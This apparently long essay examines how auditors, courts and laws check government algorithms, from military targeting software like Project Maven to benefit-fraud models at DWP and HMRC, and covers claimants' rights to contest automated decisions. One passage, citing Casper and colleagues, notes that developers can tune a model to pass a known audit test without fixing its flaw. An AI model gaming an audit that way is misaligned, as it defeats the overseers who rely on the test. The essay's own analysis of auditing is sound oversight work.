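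A check run inside Maven can still be useful, because the same platform can consult different evidence. But a model from another supplier isn't independent if it gets the same folder. CENTCOM could reduce the risk by having the software classify each building from new images and outside sources before receiving the military's label, and by sending any disagreement to a person.

AI may also help replace some of the lost specialists. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant developed by the civilian protection center cut the time for civilian assessments by 97%. At that rate, one person could in theory do the work of 33. But the figure measures speed, and a fast assessment based on an old record would still have misidentified the Minab school as a naval facility.

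A person also has to act on whatever the software finds. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. The restriction is sensible, since a faulty model could otherwise remove real hospitals from the records or add false ones. But if Maven flags a school and nobody updates the database, the flag will be in much the same position as the analyst's note of 2019.

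## How auditors test the system and its human reviewers

Correcting one target or one debt does nothing for the other cases with the same fault. To find those, someone has to audit the pipeline, which means examining it systematically against stated criteria without being one of the people who run it. A full audit covers four parts:

| Part of the pipeline | What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs |
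|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether records are right, current and matched to the right person or building | The original sources, with dates |
| Model | How often it is wrong, and about whom | The software, and cases with known answers |
| Use | Whether staff really check recommendations and follow the approved procedure | Logs, manuals and interviews |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards, including in cases the software passed over | Independent findings on a random sample |

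Auditors differ mostly in what they can see and whom they answer to. An agency's own staff see the most and can start before anyone uses the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure in which they define the scope, map who and what is involved, collect the documents, test the system, and weigh the risks before release. But these auditors work for the people whose project they may have to stop. An inspector general also sits inside a department, but is legally independent and can usually read classified files. A national audit office reports to the legislature and can demand documents from ministries. Outside researchers and journalists answer to nobody in government, but often have only public data, leaks and what they can observe.

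### What each kind of access can reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. For the model that scored the warehouse, they might work like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees the outputs | The score falls when the truck count drops from 14 to 3 |
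| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | A language model came close to leaving the warehouse off its list |
| White-box | Sees everything inside the model and can retrain it | The model responds to a feature that no test input had brought out |
| Outside-the-box | Reads the code, training data, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Developers trained the model on records that list converted schools as military sites |

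Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone is a poor way to find rare failures, because an auditor can't try every possible case. A model with 40 yes-or-no inputs has more than a trillion. The results also depend on which cases the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its outputs, as the minimum for any audit because it shows how the actual system would behave in practice, while documents describe only what the developers intended. Querying also works on any model, regardless of its internal design.

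Outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable addition for audits of benefits and targeting decisions, because so many of the faults are in records and procedures. For example, querying Maven would not have revealed an analyst's note in an unconnected database.

Owners of secret systems worry about leaks, but they can give auditors full access without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test on the owner's machines but can't copy the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which other industries already use in audits.

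### How many accepted recommendations to check

Overseers mostly hear about recommendations that someone refused or complained about. To find errors that everyone accepted, an auditor has to randomly sample the log of accepted recommendations and recheck each sampled case against the original sources.

Suppose 1% of accepted recommendations are wrong. The chance that one random case is sound is 0.99, and the chance that n random cases are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that figure must be no more than 5%:

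0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The auditor therefore needs 299 cases. A good shortcut is to divide three by the error rate, which gives 300 here and 3,000 for an error rate of 0.1%. At half an hour per case, 299 cases take about 150 hours, or roughly four weeks for one person. The number is the same whether the agency accepted 100,000 recommendations or ten million. It is a little smaller for short lists. If a list has 1,000 targets and ten are wrong, the auditor needs to check only 258.

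A sample of 299 cases with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but 1% of CENTCOM's 13,000 targets would still be 130 wrong strikes. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who spots only 80% of them needs 373 cases for equally strong evidence. A sample large enough to detect errors may still be too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If nine of the 299 cases are wrong, the best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%.

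Auditors need to sample rare groups separately. A group that makes up 1% of all cases will account for about three cases in a sample of 299, so the software could be wrong about most of the group without the auditor noticing a pattern. The auditor should also choose the cases rather than leave the choice to the agency, which is unlikely to send its worst files if asked for typical ones.

### Why the results on file mislead

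An agency can't tell how many wrong claims its software missed by looking only at the cases it investigated. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are wrong. The software flags 1,000, and caseworkers find that 300 of those are wrong. The agency can calculate a 30% success rate from its files, but it has no record of the other 200 wrong claims, which are among the 9,000 that nobody checked.

Retraining the model on such results can make things worse. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in both the north and the south of a country, and the agency investigates 900 claims in the north and 100 in the south. It finds 45 wrong claims in the north and five in the south. If developers go by the number of cases found, the north looks nine times as bad, and the retrained model will recommend even more investigations there.

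In war, damage assessors study only the sites the force struck, so the force may never learn whether the targets its officers refused were really depots. Rubble can also hide the evidence at a struck site. If analysts then record the building as a depot because it was listed as one, a mistaken strike enters the training data as a success.

The remedy is to investigate some cases that the software didn't choose. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did this with a model that flags risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. Such a model is useful, but most of the people it flags may still be honest. If 5% of random requests were fraudulent, about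 15% of flagged requests would be.

The same DWP analysis indicated that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals. Of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, DWP had enough data to test only age. Without enough data on disability, for example, neither DWP nor an auditor can tell whether the model also refers too many disabled people. DWP decided that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate.

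A random baseline can make an agency's targeting look ineffective. In 2024–25, DWP's much larger program of targeted reviews found that 20% of the claims it examined were incorrect, while a random sample for its yearly fraud statistics found 24%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest DWP would have found more incorrect claims by choosing claims at random. DWP replied that the two results are hard to compare because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews look for larger sums. This is a fair point, and DWP could settle it by publishing the average overpayment found per review in each.

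A military force can have analysts investigate a random sample of proposed targets, including ones that officers have refused. The analysts must do this before any strike, because the force can't strike random buildings to see what was inside.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An auditor can estimate s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by sampling accepted and refused cases, but must then work out the right answer in each one. Planting errors avoids this work because the auditor already knows the right answers.

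Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the item was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. The software records each result, so managers learn how often each screener detects each kind of item. Real bombs are so rare that without these tests, managers would have no record of how well most screeners detect them.

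A benefits office could similarly add 100 invented claimants, each with a known error, to a queue of 5,000 real recommendations. If reviewers catch 30 of the 100, s is about 30%, give or take nine percentage points. Suppose they also correctly refuse 45 real recommendations. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the real recommendations included about 150 errors, and reviewers approved about 105 of them. The office could also measure f, the share of sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly refuse, by adding invented claimants whose recommendations are sound.

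The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A misspelled surname is much easier to notice than a school listed in the database as a naval facility. Auditors could copy errors from successful appeals, although these include only errors that someone eventually noticed.

The number of planted errors also matters. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an office plants many more errors than occur naturally, its reviewers will probably do better than usual, and the test will overstate their normal performance. The same effect may be a reason to plant errors permanently, since doing so could keep reviewers alert.

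Auditors can run the test safely in a benefits office if the claimants are invented and have no bank account, and the software removes them before any letter goes out. Auditors should never alter a real claimant's file. A hundred extra cases at five minutes each take about eight hours of reviewers' time, which is a small amount for learning whether the review works. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. As with review times, line managers shouldn't see individual results.

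Nobody should plant false targets in a live targeting queue, because a fake target that an officer misses moves closer to a strike. When an airport screener misses a fake gun, nothing dangerous gets onto the aircraft, since the gun exists only on the screen. A software lock could stop the false target, but it could also fail, as did the Patriot crews' standby rule, which was meant to prevent an accidental launch.

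A force could instead plant errors in last month's target folders and run the test on a separate copy of the system with no link to any weapon. Officers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do at work, so the result is best read as an upper limit on s. No one has tested whether such exercises would improve real targeting reviews.

### What national auditors have found

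The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is an early example of a national audit. The government had no set of basic requirements, so the Court first developed one. It then chose nine algorithms in use, both simple and complex, that affected many people or carried a high risk.

The Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the algorithms met all the requirements. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. Among the other six, a police system that predicts where crime will occur had no check for bias. The office responsible for passport photographs couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm judged them correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organizations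 didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

These findings are mostly about safeguards, not how many people got a wrong decision, so an algorithm could pass such an audit and still make many mistakes. But the audit shows that a small team can find serious weaknesses without knowing the right answer in any individual case.

Four years later the Court examined another police system, iTrechter, which works with profiles. It described the results in written answers to the Dutch parliament's digital affairs committee, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, 2026). For about half the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified needing the personal data. They had done no data-protection impact assessment and taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages one group. But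 every profile had a clear purpose, and a public prosecutor reviewed the police's reasons for using it.

The UK's National Audit Office looked more closely at a single data-matching process in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC, the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified those who, according to airline data, had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

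HMRC knew the travel data were unreliable, because they can include people who booked a flight and never took it. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and dropped anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of those claimants ineligible, a higher share than in its other Child Benefit checks.

For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC changed the process:

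- It moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, because it was using temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it.
- Claimants who had traveled to most European countries got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The earlier letter had six pages.
- The travel data covered five years instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped each claimant's payments as soon as the enquiry began. If the payroll check had again removed 12% of cases, it would have spared about 2,900 people an enquiry. Some claimants had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home overland through Ireland, so the data recorded their departure but not their return.

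The number of people whose child benefit HMRC wrongly suspended is uncertain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the number as over 8,000, but also states that HMRC confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible, which would be about 14,000. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts it at more than 17,000 families.

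The outcome figures may also misstate how many people were ineligible. The auditors estimate that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the rollout, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC thinks the rate fell because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, either some ineligible people persuaded HMRC that they were eligible, or the pilot counted some eligible people as ineligible because they hadn't produced the paperwork. HMRC also ended payments to anyone who didn't reply to its letter, so some people counted as ineligible may only have failed to answer. An auditor would have to trace a random sample of the people who didn't reply to find out.

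Testing the software on its own would have missed much of what went wrong. The pilot had worked, and a cross-government board had approved the wider rollout, but the board's remit was data sharing, and HMRC didn't have to tell it about later changes to the process. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. An audit result applies to the process the auditors examined, so an agency that removes a check needs to test again.

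HMRC responded quickly, bringing back a simpler payroll check and restarting some payments automatically within two to four weeks of the first problems. When it resumed the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before suspending payments and at first opened only 50 cases a week. But the case is better evidence that audits can explain failures than that they prevent them, because HMRC made the emergency changes in October and November 2025, months before the audit office reported. When it made them, The Detail and the Guardian had already exposed the faulty travel data, and thousands of claimants were calling.

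### The strikes in Somalia after Project Maven

No comparable official audit of military targeting software is public, so outsiders have tried to work from casualty records. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there. He wrote the article for The Intercept with Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The arrival date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

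| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may still have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. But with so few strikes, the rise from 1 in 7 strikes to just over 1 in 5 is small enough that it could easily be chance.

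Timing alone can't show that Maven caused any of this, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

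To isolate Maven's effect, an auditor would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes made under the same rules without it. The Pentagon has not released information on which strikes used Maven. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the article, Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Its part in a 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, became public only this year, in Manson's book. Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers missed, and the commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third man, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home.

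Shabibi's firmer conclusion is that there is no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures don't support those claims, but they don't refute them either, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people without the software. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but that statement can't replace a list of which strikes used it.

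Records kept by outside groups can still force an official answer. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that accepted that two US strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike. Checking has become harder in Somalia, where the US command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

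### What stands in an auditor's way

Auditors can't examine a system that nobody has listed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems in 70 government bodies and found only 5% of the systems in the public register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and they had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. In the UK, only 11 entries in the government's algorithm register mentioned fraud in February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the US tax agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some.

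The US military's AI inventories are secret. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) also questions whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor its suppliers' systems. Classification is a good reason to keep a target list from the public, but not from an inspector general with the right clearance. The inspector could publish the number of cases sampled and the error rate without naming any targets.

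Contracts can block an audit even when nothing is classified. Two of the Dutch organizations that failed in 2022 had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. An agency should secure its audit rights before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract should let auditors run their own tests, read the logs and see the results of the supplier's internal tests. Running the auditors' tests on the supplier's own machines would largely satisfy the supplier's legitimate interest in protecting its models.

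Auditors usually can't make anyone act on what they find. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit called the reaction of the police and the migration service to its findings "particularly worrying", but could only ask the minister to step in. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation in the inspector general's report on civilian harm. In the UK, auditors have qualified their opinion on the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error in benefits. A legislature could give audits more force by requiring agencies to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, and by withholding money for expanding a system until the agency has fixed the fault or explained why it won't.

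## What affected people can demand from a government agency

A parent whose child benefit stops because travel data recorded her departure but not her return needs the agency to review her own case and restart the payments without waiting for an audit. Her right to contest the decision has six parts, and it can fail at any of them. The table shows these parts for another claimant, whose benefit stops because software linked her to a second job held by someone with the same name and birthday.

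| Part | What the agency has to do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell her about the decision, the deadline to appeal and the software's part in it | She finds out when her rent payment fails, perhaps after the deadline |
| Reasons | Name the fact and the rule behind the decision | She sends proof of her address when the dispute is about a job |
| Access to the data | Show her the payroll record and how the software matched it | She can deny having the job but can't show whose it is |
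| Correction | Remove the false match from every system that uses it | The same match stops her benefit again next month |
| Review | Give the case to someone who can reverse the decision | A clerk agrees with her but can't restart the payments |
| Remedy | Repay what she lost, and look for others with the same problem | She wins but still owes late fees, and the others never hear about it |

Agencies can dispute that there is a decision to contest. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how several legal systems would treat a restaurant owner who applies online for a COVID grant. She reaches a page that says she doesn't qualify, but she gets no reason and can't correct the form. The example comes from the Netherlands, where an authority at first refused to treat such a page as a decision. The Amsterdam District Court ruled that it was one, so the applicant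 could appeal. Most of the systems would also entitle the owner to reasons. The UK has no absolute duty to give them, though fairness may require it.

### The due-process test in US courts

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and property includes benefits the person already receives. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). To decide whether an agency must add a safeguard, such as a hearing, a court weighs three factors:

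1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far the safeguard would reduce that risk
3. what the safeguard would cost the government in money and work.

As a rough rule, a safeguard is worth adding if Δ × V > B, where Δ is the drop in the chance of a wrong decision, V is the harm a wrong decision does, and B is the safeguard's cost per case. Suppose phoning the employer costs $20 and cuts wrongful stoppages from 12% of cases to 4%. If a wrongful stoppage does $1,500 of harm, each call prevents $120 of harm on average. Courts don't usually make this calculation, and some losses, such as a home, are hard to price.

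George Eldridge argued that the government had to give him a hearing before stopping his disability benefits, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare payments in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970). The Court ruled that a later hearing was enough, partly because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and the decisions relied heavily on doctors' reports. It also noted that the agency gave people its reasons in advance, let them see the file and let them respond in writing. An agency that keeps its formula secret can't rely on that part of the ruling.

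People challenging a formula sometimes need access to the data used to build it, as well as to their own records. In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a formula that set their Medicaid care budgets. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order blocking budget cuts because the state's notices hadn't explained them. The state had also called the formula a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine it, they found serious problems with its data. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho lawyers brought the case, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, then built the formula on the rest. The claimants could not have found this fault by checking their own records. In 2016 the trial court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process and ordered the state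 to fix it.

In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), teachers challenged performance scores that a company calculated using a secret method. The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores with the information they had. It also wouldn't correct an individual teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The judge let the due-process claim go to trial. He accepted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but said the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

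This seems the right way to treat trade secrets, since the company keeps its code secret and the agency bears the consequences of buying something nobody can check. But the district settled before trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify. The judge had also rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational use.

### US federal rules for high-impact AI

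Few claimants can afford a constitutional lawsuit, so the rules agencies set for themselves matter more day to day. The main one is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Under the memo, AI is presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits or for detecting fraud in government services.

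Memo M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put seven practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. These include testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and, "when appropriate," a timely human review with a chance to appeal. Notice to affected people isn't among the seven, though *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) lists it as a requirement of the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced.

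The memo has other gaps:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations or increase the overall risk.
- It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency just for ignoring it.
- It doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. A program that stops a benefit whenever two records disagree could therefore fall outside it.

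Excluding rule-based software has little to do with the harm to the claimant. Conticelli finds that almost none of the legal systems she compares treat a decision differently based on the kind of algorithm used.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 partly fills this gap. It generally requires an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching records to verify it independently before cutting a federal benefit. The agency must then tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, usually 30 days if the program has no period of its own. By contrast, the UK's HMRC suspended child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry.

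Compliance with the OMB memo has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department reclassified two tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Department of Homeland Security had not posted an update. One of its high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identities by biometric matching.

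In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave agencies another way to avoid the high-impact label. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that the output is usually not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that this reasoning can exempt a tool from the safeguards even when it has a large effect on the outcome.

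OPM's reasoning is fair if the official does all this. But people often defer to software, and an agency that assumes independent review has no reason to check whether it happens. A better rule would treat the tool as high-impact until the agency shows that its officials catch mistakes, for example by planting errors in the tool's output.

The data may also be getting harder to access. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) covers new guidance on which AI-related materials agencies should preserve. An applicant therefore can't assume that the agency kept the AI summary an official read before rejecting them.

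### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Government agencies usually rely on a law, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

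The word "solely" seems to let an agency escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no useful rights against either company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

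A benefits agency that buys fraud scores and stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score is much like the lender in the ruling. The ruling is less clear about scores that an agency produces for its own caseworkers, but the reasoning should apply there too. Records of how often caseworkers override the scores would be good evidence of how strongly they draw on them. The Polish job-centre staff, who almost never changed a profile, seem to have drawn on the software very strongly.

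In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the check had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not.

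Huang and Grote point out a weakness in that last suggestion, since a company can choose to disclose a harmless counterfactual. The customer should therefore also use her separate GDPR rights to get a copy of her data and have errors corrected. The Court required a company that claims trade secrecy to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. European governments can't let trade secrecy override access in every case. In the US, according to Conticelli, the owner's interest generally prevails, while Italian courts have let people with a direct legal interest see the source code.

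### The AI Act's right to an explanation

These GDPR rights to an explanation still apply only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, would also help people when an official makes the decision using software. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organization for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that this explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 gives a right only to an explanation, so a person needs other law to get the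 decision reversed.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although it is hard to be sure. Austria's social affairs ministry gave that start date in April 2025 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules, doesn't change it. The law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their old dates.

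However, the right in Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify the listed sensitive uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An agency could argue that the right doesn't cover those uses before then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The agency could also argue that the amended Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the classification rules start only if their design later changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. A claimant can cite Article 86 now, but would be wise to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law as well.

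### Canada and the UK

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised in 2025, imposes most of its duties on the agency before anyone complains. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, so it still applies when a person is involved. The agency fills in a public questionnaire that gives the system one of four impact levels. It must tell people in advance that it uses automation, explain decisions afterwards and tell people how to challenge them. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it. The Directive's weakness is that it is internal policy for federal bodies, so claimants mostly depend on the government to enforce it.

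The UK has moved toward allowing more automated decisions and letting people object afterward. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the change took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give the person information about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Since June 2026, organizations must also have a process for data-protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

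These UK safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Canada's approach is better for people who are unlikely to complain, because it doesn't depend on a complaint, but the UK's gives a determined claimant a firmer legal right. Neither country has published results showing which approach gets more wrong decisions reversed.

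### Contestability before the purchase

Landau and colleagues direct many of their 17 recommendations at the stages before a system is in use, because by the time a claimant appeals, the agency may have signed a contract that prevents it from answering. They want tenders and contracts to require contestability as a core feature and to stop suppliers from using trade secrets to obstruct a challenge. They also want the federal government to impose the same requirement on states that run federal programs, which would cover a system like Idaho's.

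Their advice on design is fairly demanding:

- Agencies should tell the public before they decide to automate, while a challenge to the whole system can still prevent harm.
- Designers should involve the people affected and the lawyers who handle their appeals.
- Before launch, the agency should test the appeal process itself with realistic cases, and nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system.
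- Appeal judges should receive training in how automated systems go wrong.
- Every system should have an "off-ramp," meaning a way to stop using it if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions.

The off-ramp is hard to maintain because an agency can't return to its old process in a week if it has dismissed its experienced caseworkers. It would have to keep some of them. The recommendations come from a two-day workshop of officials, companies, lawyers and advocates rather than a trial, but they do draw on direct experience. Landau and colleagues describe a participant with severe physical disabilities who found it difficult to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need.

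The recommendations built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An agency can still adopt most of them through its own contracts.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies that look for fraud have a good reason to keep some of their detection criteria secret. Suppose software flags grant applications that arrive between 2 and 4 a.m. from a device used for five other applications. If the agency publishes this rule, organized fraudsters will apply at noon from different devices, with almost no extra effort.

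An agency can separate the signals that start an enquiry from the facts that justify a decision. It can keep the signals secret, as long as auditors check them for errors and discrimination, but it should disclose the facts before it acts on them. An honest claimant rarely needs to know the signals. She does need to know, for example, that the agency thinks she has worked at a particular bakery since March, and telling her so doesn't teach anyone to cheat.

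This separation fails if the agency stops payments because of the signals alone. The claimant would then have to disprove a suspicion without knowing what it is based on. An agency that says it can't disclose its reasons without helping fraudsters probably doesn't yet have enough evidence to stop the payment.

Some "gaming" is also just compliance. If an agency publishes a rule that claimants must report a change of address within two weeks, and more of them then do so, they are doing what the agency wants.

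### Slow and little-used appeals

A stronger objection is that few people appeal. Landau and colleagues list some reasons: many people can't pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and appeals involve confusing paperwork and time away from work or caring duties.

A low rate of challenges doesn't show that a system works, because people may not appeal wrong decisions. Landau and colleagues sensibly suggest treating a high rate as a sign of a faulty system. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits and 1,000 of the decisions are wrong. If 60 of those 1,000 people appeal and 36 win, 964 errors remain. The agency can also report that it reversed only 0.36% of its decisions, although 10% were wrong. The same problem came up in Mathews v. Eldridge, where the reversal rates cited by the two sides ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed at one stage.

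An appeal can also be decided too late to help. In Eldridge's time, a claimant waited more than a year between losing benefits and getting a decision after a hearing. An agency can prevent this gap by continuing to pay until the review ends. If a review takes eight weeks and the benefit is $200 a week, the agency can lose at most $1,600 on an ineligible claimant, and it may recover some of that. An eligible claimant who goes eight weeks without the money may lose far more.

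The agency can also use successful appeals to find other errors. If 12 of the 36 people who won their appeals had been confused with someone who shared their name and birthday, the agency should search for every other decision based on such a match. If it found and corrected another 300 errors, that would be over eight times as many as the appeals corrected, and none of those people would have to fill in a form. This is why Abiri wants remedies to correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

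If appeals become easier, agencies may receive many more of them, especially now that a language model can write one in seconds. Landau and colleagues raised a similar worry about bots overwhelming public consultations. An agency could handle many simple disputes quickly by asking for one document, such as a letter from the bakery, and keep full hearings for the rest.

### What national-security exemptions remove

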